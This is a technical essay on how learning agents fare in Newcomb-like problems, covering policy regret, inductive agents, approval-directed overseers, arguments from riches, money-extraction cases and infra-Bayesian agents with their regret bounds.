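Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to fix a flaw in the usual measure, external regret. In their setting, a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action, which may depend on all the player's choices so far. They point out that external regret compares the player with an impossible situation, in which the player makes different choices but the opponent still responds to the original ones.

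A learner can exploit this. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, every action loses in the next round. A learner that keeps taking it loses nearly every round but has almost no external regret, because no alternative would have done better against the same moves. Arora and colleagues remark that such a learner is only learning to make its competitors look bad. Two-boxing against a predictor has the same effect, because it keeps the opaque box empty, and one-boxing with the box empty would have earned nothing.

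But no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the opponent's memory is unlimited. Let p be the probability that the learner's first action is y. In every round after the first, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 if that first action was y and 0 if it wasn't. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always taking some other action would lose nothing. If there are two actions, at least one has a probability of ½ or more of being chosen first, so an opponent that uses that action as y can make the policy regret at least (T − 1)/2. The external regret is 0, because in each round all actions lose the same amount.

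Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the two-door problem if the predictor judges the agent by its first choice and never revises that judgement. The predictor's memory then replaces the locked door. The opaque box is full in every later round if the agent takes one box in the first round, and empty if it takes both. Taking both boxes first is therefore a trap, because the agent can then earn at most 5 per round, when one-boxing throughout would have earned 10.

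An agent that knew this predictor would start with one box. But another predictor might do the reverse and reward an agent for starting with both. Let q be the probability that a learner starts with one box. After the first round, it can earn 15 per round if it started with the choice its predictor rewards, and 5 otherwise. The best constant choice earns 10 per round against the first predictor and 15 against the contrary one, so in the long run the learner's policy regret per round is at least

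first predictor: 10 − [15q + 5(1 − q)] = 5 − 10q

contrary predictor: 15 − [5q + 15(1 − q)] = 10q

Whatever q is, one of these is at least 2.5. Traps and Newcomb-like problems therefore overlap as obstacles to learning. A predictor with a long enough memory is a trap, and a learner that doesn't know which predictor it faces can't be sure of avoiding it.

### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

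If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a simple change to an ordinary learner is enough. The learner holds each choice for a block of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and treats the block's average result as the result of a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current choice, so it responds as it would to a player who had always made that choice.

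When the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice (m = 1), taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one in any single round. Over a block of ten rounds, however, one-boxing averages 9 or 10 per round, depending on the previous block, and two-boxing averages 5 or 6, so the learner sees that one-boxing is better. The two choices would look equal over blocks of two rounds, and one-boxing looks better over blocks of three or more.

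If the original learner's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the new one over T rounds is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the middle term, which covers the rounds when the opponent still remembers the previous choice, but they give the learner fewer blocks to learn from. For EXP3, a standard algorithm whose external regret grows like √T, the best block length gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). With two actions, losses between 0 and 1, and m = 1, the policy regret bound for a million rounds is about 43,000, using blocks of about 47 rounds and ignoring smaller terms. Without blocks, the bound on EXP3's external regret is about 3,100.

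Arora and colleagues left open whether EXP3 needs the blocks to have low policy regret. The predictor that repeats the last choice shows that it does. Against this predictor, each round of one-boxing adds 5 to external regret, so any learner with sublinear external regret must take both boxes in nearly every round. It then earns about 5 per round, while constant one-boxing would earn 10. This applies to EXP3 without blocks, because its external regret is sublinear even against opponents that adapt.

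The bound compares the learner only with constant choices, which can be a weak standard. If Death always goes to the city the agent chose last time, always staying in Damascus and always fleeing both fail, while alternating between the cities always succeeds. A learner could have no policy regret and still die nearly every time. Arora and colleagues extend their result to comparisons with strategies that switch a fixed number of times, but this doesn't cover alternating, which requires a switch in every round.

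### Policies as levers

A predictor that reads the current policy needs no memory, and a learner can deal with it by treating each policy as a lever. "Always one box" yields 10 and "always both" yields 5, so an ordinary learner soon prefers the first. Death in Damascus also requires levers for mixed policies. With probabilities in steps of 0.1 there are eleven levers, and the one for an even mixture yields the optimal 5. The drawback is the number of levers, since an agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has 1,048,576 deterministic policies, before counting mixtures.

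Selection can favour one-boxing in the same way without anyone learning. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) is named after a type of economic model in which dispositions spread according to the payoffs of the choices they produce. Suppose each disposition multiplies in proportion to its reward, 10 for one-boxers and 5 for two-boxers. The ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers then doubles every generation, so one-boxers who start as 1 per cent of the population are a majority after seven. This works only if the predictor recognises each agent's disposition. If it responded only to the population average, two-boxers would earn 5 more than one-boxers and spread instead.

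### Doing what has worked well in the past

A learner can also score its choices without assigning them to policies. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that a learner that chooses this way ends up following evidential decision theory. The average reward after an action estimates the expected reward conditional on that action, which is its evidential value. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial, but notes that people often find this description of evidential theory surprising.

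Oesterheld and colleagues turn the idea into an exact criterion for what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, and in each it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it, but doesn't describe the world. The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent doesn't take.

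The criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent may reject it only on the basis of tests. In these tests, the agent follows the hypothesis's recommendations, and the rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

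An auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner then pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Hypotheses also receive small allowances, so that even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. For example, the i-th hypothesis might receive 1/(n · i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, these allowances add up to about 24. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed that sum, so its average overestimation per round is at most about 0.000024.

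### When an inductive agent takes one box

We can apply this to Newcomb's problem by dividing the payoffs by 15, so that a full opaque box is worth 2/3 and the transparent box 1/3. If the predictor always foresees the agent's choice, the agent receives 2/3 whenever it follows the hypothesis "take one box and expect 2/3". The agent can reject this hypothesis only a finite number of times, so from some round on, its estimate is at least 2/3. Because it doesn't overestimate, it must also receive 2/3 on average. Two-boxing yields only 1/3, so the agent takes one box in nearly every round.

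The agent still takes one box when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor errs at random one time in ten, one-boxing averages 0.6 and two-boxing 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if an option's payoffs are random and the hypotheses can compute their mean, the agent comes to earn at least that mean, which here requires taking one box.

But the predictor must foresee the tests. If an agent habitually takes both boxes and the predictor knows only the probabilities of its actions, random tests of one-boxing fail just as random exploration does, and the agent may keep taking both boxes forever. The auction uses no randomness, so a predictor that knows the hypotheses and the history can foresee every test.

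The agent also tries to maximise only the current round's reward. Against the predictor that repeats the agent's last choice, "take both boxes" can promise 1 after a round of one-boxing and 1/3 after a round of two-boxing, and the agent always receives the promised reward when it takes both boxes. It therefore learns to take both boxes and earns 1/3 per round. The agent one-boxes when its choice is merely evidence of the forecast, but not when its choice causes the next forecast.

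Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues say that learners with low external regret necessarily converge to defecting. With the earlier payoffs, each player can secure 1 by defecting, and both get 3 if both cooperate. The theorem is that, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than 1, some pair of inductive agents converges arbitrarily close to it. This doesn't guarantee that a given pair will cooperate, because many patterns with frequent defection also give each player more than 1.

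All these guarantees hold only in the limit and depend on testing hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for jumping off a cliff, an inductive agent must keep testing it, however badly earlier tests went. The agent therefore has the same difficulty with traps as Cohen and colleagues' asymptotically optimal agents.

### Why a learner may still pet the kitten

Whether such learners avoid the kitten, as evidential reasoning might suggest, depends on how the parasite is related to their trials. Suppose the agent has the parasite at a random half of its encounters and chooses when to test petting independently of whether it has the parasite. Petting then averages −4 in the tests, which is its causal value. A hypothesis that recommends petting and promises slightly less than −4 therefore passes its tests, so the agent must come to earn about −4 on average. Always abstaining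 earns −5, so the agent pets the kitten.

The theorem on random payoffs covers this case if every method the agent could compute for selecting rounds would pick rounds with the same average payoff. The parasite could break this condition only by influencing the agent's choices. If it made the agent test petting only when infected, the tests would average −9. The agent would then reject petting and average −5, never learning that petting would have averaged −4.

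A learner that just averages its past rewards also pets the kitten if it chooses its trials independently of the parasite. If the parasite influences those choices as in Everitt and colleagues' example, the learner's averages match the evidential values, so it abstains. If the parasite is permanent, the learner's own record can't contain the misleading correlation. A carrier gets −9 from petting and −10 from abstaining, and a healthy agent gets 1 and 0, so both learn to pet. The correlation appears only when a learner adds other agents' records to its own.

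### When an overseer computes the reward

So far the reward has been the money itself. In practice, someone may have to estimate how well an action turned out, and that estimate requires a decision theory too. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, which stands for the reward function in reinforcement learning.

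In Newcomb's problem with the usual dollar payoffs and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer that sees only which boxes the agent took has to estimate the money. An evidential overseer gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty gives one-boxing 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. The agent's action is connected to the score only by causing it, so causal and evidential agents both choose whichever action the overseer scores higher, which is one-boxing if the overseer is evidential and two-boxing if it is causal.

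If the overseer sees the money, the score is the amount of money, whichever theory the overseer favours. An evidential agent expects more money from taking one box and a causal agent expects more from taking both, so the agent's decision theory determines the result. Oesterheld proves this for all combinations of causal and evidential agents and overseers, assuming a single decision and an agent that already has a model of the world. If the overseer learns something from both the action and the world, both theories may matter.

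A causal overseer who sees only the action has to give either inaccurate scores or what it regards as bad incentives. Once the agent has taken both boxes, the overseer agrees that the agent has probably received only $1,000. But if it scores actions by this accurate estimate, the agent will learn to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake. Trial-and-error learning doesn't remove the problem, because the agent learns only from the overseer's scores. If the overseer gave the inaccurate scores, two-boxing would appear to pay $1,000 more in every round.

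### The argument from riches

A preference for policy regret assumes that agents who end up with more have chosen better. Philosophers call the corresponding case against causal theory the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets it out like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow evidential theory are richer, on average, than agents who follow causal theory.
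2. The best explanation is that evidential theory gives rational advice and causal theory gives irrational advice.
3. So evidential theory gives rational advice in this problem, and causal theory doesn't.

One could instead argue directly that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximise expected return. Wells objects that expected return in this sense is just evidential value, so the argument assumes what it has to prove.

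Wells accepts the first premise but rejects the second. Like the two-boxer who compared one-boxers to business-class passengers, he thinks one-boxers' wealth comes from their opportunities, not their decisions. In his own comparison, the opaque box contains a million if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes, and blue-eyed agents happen to take one box. He argues that one-boxers are in the same position if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, because they tend to have the neural property that the predictor rewards.

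The comparison is weaker for a learner, because changing a policy doesn't change anyone's eye colour but does change the forecast of a predictor that reads policies. Wells stipulates that his agents forget every round and believe each decision is a one-off. A learner that remembers can see that full boxes appear when it adopts one policy and stop appearing when it adopts another. Its opportunities then depend partly on its policy, so counting them as luck ignores something it could have learned to control.

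Wells also gives a case in which everyone has an equal opportunity and evidential agents do worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which is plainly a waste of money. A predictor has forecast which it will do and controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, a coin toss sets the light. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values after seeing the light are:

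| Light | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

An evidential agent that sees the light therefore pays whatever the light shows, and averages −$2,000. Because it knows this beforehand, it prefers to pay $2,000 not to see the light. It then takes the box for free and averages −$1,000, including the fee. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and averages $1,000.

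A learner that kept separate averages for each state of the light would also learn to pay, if the predictor foresaw its trials. A learner that scored whole policies would not, because "always pay" averages −$2,000 and "always take it for free" averages $1,000. External regret also favors taking it for free, since the coin flip determines what the box holds. So the case is an objection to evidential reasoning about single actions but not to policy regret.

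### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, has a different objection to the evidentialists' use of the argument, which is that their success doesn't generalise. When the boxes are transparent, evidential agents end up as poor as causal agents, and followers of some third theory could ask both why they aren't rich. Greene still accepts success as a standard, but wants a theory whose followers succeed in both versions of the problem.

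Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing a drug. In Newcomb's problem, the experiment's independent variable could be either the act or the agent's decision theory. If the experimenter varies the act and controls for everything it doesn't cause, including the forecast, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory, the forecast changes too, and theories that recommend one box do better. Greene concludes that one can care only about causal effects and still favour one-boxing. External regret differs from policy regret in the same way, because it evaluates a change of action rather than a change of policy.

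This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because a causalist can reply that nobody chooses a decision theory while standing in front of the boxes. An agent that could bind itself to one-boxing beforehand would often do so, and some philosophers don't blame a decision rule for disasters that strike only agents who can't bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) examines this defence and suggests rejecting it.

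### Paying to lose

The reply about unequal opportunities is less persuasive if a causal agent could have declined to buy anything. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. A box the buyer chooses therefore contains $3 with probability 0.25, and buying it loses 25 cents on average.

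A causal buyer buys anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities it assigns to the seller having predicted no purchase, the first box or the second. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with probability ½ or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

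Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which weakens the objection a causalist may raise that she can't predict the buyer. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still sees a causal value of at least 5 cents, and she makes about 5.5 cents per sale. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

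The buyer could toss a coin, but causal theory never strictly prefers this, and the seller can discourage it by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer list four other responses: treating such cases as irrelevant, accepting the losses as rational, amending causal theory while keeping two-boxing, or giving up two-boxing. A causalist who accepts the losses could still say that people who refuse the offer could have done better, since the seller usually fills both boxes for someone she expects to refuse.

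A learner would learn from experience to stop buying from a seller who foresees its actual purchases, because its average return from buying would settle at −25 cents. If the seller knew only the learner's probabilities and drew her prediction from them, the learner could make money. Buying each box half the time, the ratifiable policy, would earn 50 cents per round, but buying each a third of the time and otherwise refusing would earn about 67 cents.

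### Kosoy and Demski on regret and commitment

Kosoy and Demski discussed what we should expect a learner to achieve in comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to ask how an agent should act on a given model without asking how it could have learned the model. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Kosoy argues, any reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing because that earns more money, and it will come to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. Bell and colleagues later showed that this holds if the predictor foresees the learner's actual choices, or if the predictor learns from those choices and the learner looks far enough ahead, but that it can fail if the predictor knows only the probabilities of those choices.

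Demski's counterexample is an agent that cares very little about the future. Suppose its discount factor is 0.4 and the predictor predicts that it will repeat its last choice. One-boxing loses 5 now and gains 10 next round, but that gain is worth only 4 now, so the agent takes both boxes. Kosoy accepts this result because the agent prefers short-term gains and is getting what it prefers. Demski replies that the agent can still regret not having followed the one-boxing strategy, and that the right definition of regret might let a learner one-box. He imagines a predictor that has studied the agent before the first round and so is likely to be right from the start.

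The total discounted rewards show what they disagree about:

| Opaque box in the first round | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty for every policy | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Full for every policy | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Full only for a one-boxing policy | 16.7 | 8.3 |

If the first forecast doesn't depend on the policy, two-boxing is better by about 1.7, whatever the forecast was, but if it does, one-boxing earns twice as much. Kosoy asks how the agent would know that the first forecast is accurate. It would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and it would then learn a model in which one-boxing makes predictors fill the box. Demski's worry remains for the last such problem an agent expects to meet, because it then has no future reward to gain from one-boxing.

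They also disagree about which predictors a learner should have to do well against. Kosoy once joked about a "predictor" whose only line of code makes it defect, with a comment that it defects only because it knows the agent will. No policy could change its behaviour, so an agent that does badly against it hasn't made a mistake. Demski agrees that an agent can ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but there is no obvious point at which a predictor becomes too weak to matter.

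Commitments might help an agent learn in cases where it otherwise can't. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying averages $4,950 per round, yet an agent that has just seen tails only loses by paying. Kosoy doubts that an agent could learn from experience that its reward on heads depends on what it would have done on tails. If the agent can commit before the toss, it can observe that it receives the $10,000 on heads in rounds when it has committed to pay.

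Demski fears that a learner might make foolish commitments before it knows enough and suffer for them forever. Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time. The blocks of Arora and colleagues work similarly, since a learner that holds a choice for 47 rounds has in effect made a commitment that expires. Demski would prefer to define a good standard of regret first and then judge commitment schemes by whether they help an agent meet it. As Kosoy concedes, expiry doesn't solve the separate problem of traps, because a predictor that never forgets will still remember the commitment after it ends.

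## Learners that plan for the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian learner often cannot learn a model of its predictor. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that a learner has to compute the predictions of all its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must be easier to compute than the learner itself. The hypotheses therefore cannot include a predictor that simulates the learner, so realizability fails and the Bayesian guarantees no longer hold.

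Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit might be 0 while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns probabilities to all the bits, so it may be badly wrong about the odd ones. Averaging many such hypotheses doesn't help, because the average also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be the set of all distributions under which the even bits are 0, and this hypothesis is true whatever the odd bits are. The theory still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the agent's sets must contain the true environment.

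### Judging a policy by the worst member of a set

When there are only two outcomes, such a set is an interval. Say a machine shows red or green, and the hypothesis is that the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.45. An infra-Bayesian agent values a policy at its lowest expected reward over the set. A bet that pays 1 on red is therefore worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on green is worth 0.55. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval would use its midpoint and value the bets at 0.375 and 0.625.

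The agent sometimes has a reason to hedge that a Bayesian never has. If the interval ran from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour would be worth 0.3 in the worst case, but half a bet on each would pay 0.5 for certain.

An agent with several hypotheses gives each a prior weight, as a Bayesian would. It then takes the worst case within each hypothesis's set and averages the results using those weights. With equal weights on the intervals from 0.3 to 0.45 and from 0.6 to 0.8, the bet on red is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

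### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Kosoy warns that an agent can abandon its own best plan if it learns from an observation in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent is told only that the ball isn't yellow, and wins 1 if it guesses the colour correctly.

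Before the draw, a plan to guess red wins on red or yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. A plan to guess black wins on black or yellow, which always has a probability of 2/3, so the agent plans to guess black. After hearing "not yellow", it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution. The probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. The agent switches to red because red now has the better worst case.

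The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping account of the branches that the observation ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the objects it works on. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value

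λ · E_μ[f] + b

After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ consistent with the observation and adds the expected reward from the removed part to the offset b. If a share y of the balls is yellow, b becomes y, and the remaining weights are 1/3 for red and 2/3 − y for black. Guessing red is worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 in the worst case. Guessing black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every action, and rescaling the remaining weights gives Bayes' rule.

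### Making a wrong prediction impossible

A Newcomb-like problem needs one more device, because an ordinary hypothesis can't refer to the agent's policy. Kosoy's encoding leaves the prediction open and attaches a consequence to a mistake:

1. The predictor writes down any one of the agent's possible policies. The hypothesis gives no probabilities for which one.
2. The predictor fills the boxes according to what it wrote.
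3. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the agent gets the contents of the boxes it takes.
4. If the action contradicts the prediction, the agent gets an infinite reward.

The last step sounds absurd, but it agrees with everything the agent will ever see, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. With 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one, the rewards are:

| Action | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes | Worst case |
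|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Take both | infinite | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes one box. Without the fourth step, planning for the worst case would make it take both, because taking one box could earn 0 and taking both would earn at least 5.

Kosoy at first regarded the infinite reward as ad hoc. It follows more naturally if a hypothesis can mark an event as impossible by assigning it the empty set of distributions, because the minimum over an empty set counts as infinite.

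A later version uses losses and lets the probabilities in a hypothesis add up to less than 1. The missing probability is assigned to a contradiction, which adds nothing to the expected loss. Suppose the loss is 15 minus the reward. When the prediction is right, one-boxing has a loss of 5 and two-boxing has a loss of 10. A wrong prediction is a contradiction, so the loss is 0 for either choice. The agent minimizes its largest expected loss, so it again ignores wrong predictions and takes one box.

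In Newcomb's problem alone, this result follows directly from what we assumed. We could have crossed out the two impossible cases by hand, and an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions a probability of 0 would also take one box. But the encoding is meant as one hypothesis among many, which a learner can adopt because it fits the record. In other problems, it also leads to choices that differ from an evidential agent's.

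### The condition for an optimal policy

The encoding works for any problem with a fixed number of steps in which the probability of the next observation depends on the agent's policy and the observations so far. The hidden state consists of a predicted policy and those observations. If the agent's action agrees with the predicted policy, the next observation follows the probabilities given by the problem. An action that disagrees is a contradiction. When the episode ends, the predictor may predict a new policy, and the problem starts again.

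If the problem is pseudocausal, the agent's best policy under this encoding is also the best policy for the real problem. Pseudocausality requires that some optimal policy π* have the following property. If another policy π acts as π* would in every course of events that can occur under π, then π is also optimal.

The condition matters because the predictor may expect π while the agent follows the best policy, π*. If the two policies differ only in situations that never arise when the predictor expects π, nothing ever contradicts the prediction, and the agent gets the results of π even though it follows π*. A pessimistic agent must plan for that possibility, and doing so does no harm only if π's results are just as good.

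The theorem concerns repeated episodes and a discount factor γ that approaches 1. If the problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss under the encoding approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. Policies that are optimal for the encoding in this limit are also optimal for the real problem. This result is about planning with a given hypothesis. A learning guarantee also requires the learner to have the encoding among its hypotheses and achieve low regret with respect to it.

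### Blackmail, mugging and cosmic rays

In XOR blackmail, an agent's house has termites with probability 0.01, and termites would cost the agent $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

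Refusing is the better policy. An agent that pays gets the letter whenever it has no termites, so its expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when it has termites, and its expected loss is $10,000. If the predictor wrongly expected a refusing agent to pay, the letter would come in the 99 per cent of cases without termites, and the agent would contradict the prediction by refusing. Its expected loss would still be $10,000, all of it from termites.

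The same calculation covers counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands tails, and gives it $10,000 if the coin lands heads, but only if it expects the agent would pay on tails. The loss is $10,000 minus the reward in this problem, and 1 minus the reward in the cosmic ray problem, in which a fault with probability 0.01 makes the agent take action b.

| Problem | Policy | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong | Worst case |
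|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| | pay | 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | 5,050 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| | refuse | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cosmic rays | take b | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | take a | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

In each case, the policy with the smaller worst-case loss is the best policy, and the predictor may be perfect.

In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they have seen tails. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the loss from the heads branch, through the offset. That loss is 0 if the predictor predicted payment and ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 if it predicted refusal. Paying after tails adds ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 if the predictor predicted payment and nothing if it predicted refusal, so the worst-case total is 5,050. Refusing adds nothing if the predictor predicted payment but 5,000 if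 it predicted refusal, so the worst-case total is 10,000. The agent therefore pays, as it planned to before the toss.

The cosmic ray problem has no predictor, so the "prediction" is the policy that the hypothesis assigns to the agent. The evidential agent went wrong because it divided by the small probability of b, which left faults making up most of the remaining probability. Without that division, everything the agent does instead of b counts as a contradiction. If the agent believes that it takes b on 0.1 per cent of fault-free steps, b has a loss of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and a has a loss of about 0.99, so the agent takes b.

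Leaving out the division is not enough if the agent has a fixed belief about itself. If an agent were certain of taking b on every fault-free step, taking a would be impossible, so the agent would assign a loss of 0 to action a and take it. It would always do the opposite of what it was certain it would do. The encoding solves this by leaving the agent's policy open, and action b then comes out ahead by 0.02 to 1.01.

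### Where the predictor has to make mistakes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. Whether an infra-Bayesian agent succeeds depends on which situation the predictor considers.

Suppose first that the predictor leaves the second box empty exactly when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor expected this agent to take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, it would have to leave that box empty, and the agent would contradict the prediction by taking only that box. The worst case is therefore a full box, and the agent gets 15.

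Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it full. Taking one box on seeing it full would earn 10. But a predictor that wrongly expected the agent to take both would leave the box empty, and the agent could never prove it wrong, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. In the worst case, the box is always empty, so the agent takes both boxes and expects 5. What it would do on seeing a full box doesn't affect its worst case, so the theory doesn't require it to take only one.

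Noise restores the guarantee. Let the predictor fill the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that takes one box whenever it sees a full one will then sooner or later contradict a wrong prediction. If the predictor were wrong in all of n episodes, the average loss would be

10 · (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, that is 9.9 for one episode, 3.7 for 100 and about 0.0004 for 1,000. The loss from a correct prediction is 5, so over a long run the agent can plan for correct predictions and take one box. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so a predictor that errs once in a million rounds is little help to an agent that will play a thousand. If a contradiction brought infinite reward, any ε above 0 would be enough in a single episode.

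Kosoy is inclined to think we shouldn't expect success without the noise. A learner that sees something its hypothesis rules out has good reason to discard the hypothesis. If an agent was certain that a box would be empty and then sees that it is full, it can hardly keep following a plan based on that certainty. Decision theorists already accept that some problems are unfair, such as one in which the predictor punishes a certain kind of agent, and Kosoy proposes pseudocausality as part of the standard of fairness. A critic could reply that a full box is an ordinary observation, which a good learner should be able to handle. The dispute matters less in practice if every real predictor sometimes errs, though the 1/ε rounds remain a drawback.

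Kosoy's broader claim is that in repeated Newcomb-like games that are pseudocausal, an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner provably converges to the optimal reward, while classical learners in general don't. In XOR blackmail, for instance, a learner that records what follows the letter finds that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it learns to pay. "Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner" here means any learner that meets the standard of low regret, and Kosoy concedes that this standard isn't yet an algorithm. A learner could meet it by treating whole policies as levers and trying them blindly, but it would then make no use of regularities in the world.

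### What low regret means against a set

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds for concrete algorithms. In each round the agent takes an action a, and a model M assigns to that action a set of distributions M(a). Nature picks any distribution from the set, and may choose it in light of everything that has happened so far. If M is true, regret after T rounds is

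T · V − E[r₁ + … + r_T], where V is the highest value over actions a of the lowest expected reward over M(a)

The learner is therefore compared with an agent that knows the true model and expects the worst from it. The more usual comparison with the best policy in hindsight doesn't work here, because in some robust decision processes that kind of regret grows exponentially with episode length.

The guarantee also holds against the predictor that never forgets, because the standard is lower. If the model lets the predictor fill or empty the opaque box as it likes, the worst case is 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. A learner that takes both boxes and earns 5 per round therefore has no regret, although a different first move might have earned it 10. The same holds for real traps. If the model is broad enough to include the bad room behind the door, the guaranteed reward is 0, which every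 agent achieves.

Appel and Kosoy treat two cases. In robust linear bandits, the sets come from linear constraints, and regret grows like √T. It also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, where an earlier bound of Kosoy's grew with the square of that number. In the second case the agent acts in episodes of H steps, in a world with S states and A actions, and nature chooses among the permitted transitions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret over T episodes is at most

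√(H² · S³ · A · T)

With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, this bound is about 632,000 after a million episodes, or 0.63 per episode. After a hundred million episodes, it is 0.063 per episode. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3).

The algorithm's estimate of what nature will do has to agree with the true model and also not overstate the reward. Suppose the true model says only that a lever gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the lever always gives 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, but an agent that relies on it will get less than it expects in every round. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor that profits when the market's odds fall outside the model's sets, and another, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds overstate the reward. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and both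 kinds of error stay small. With 1,000 models and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the total squared error, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, stays below about 12, however long the market runs.

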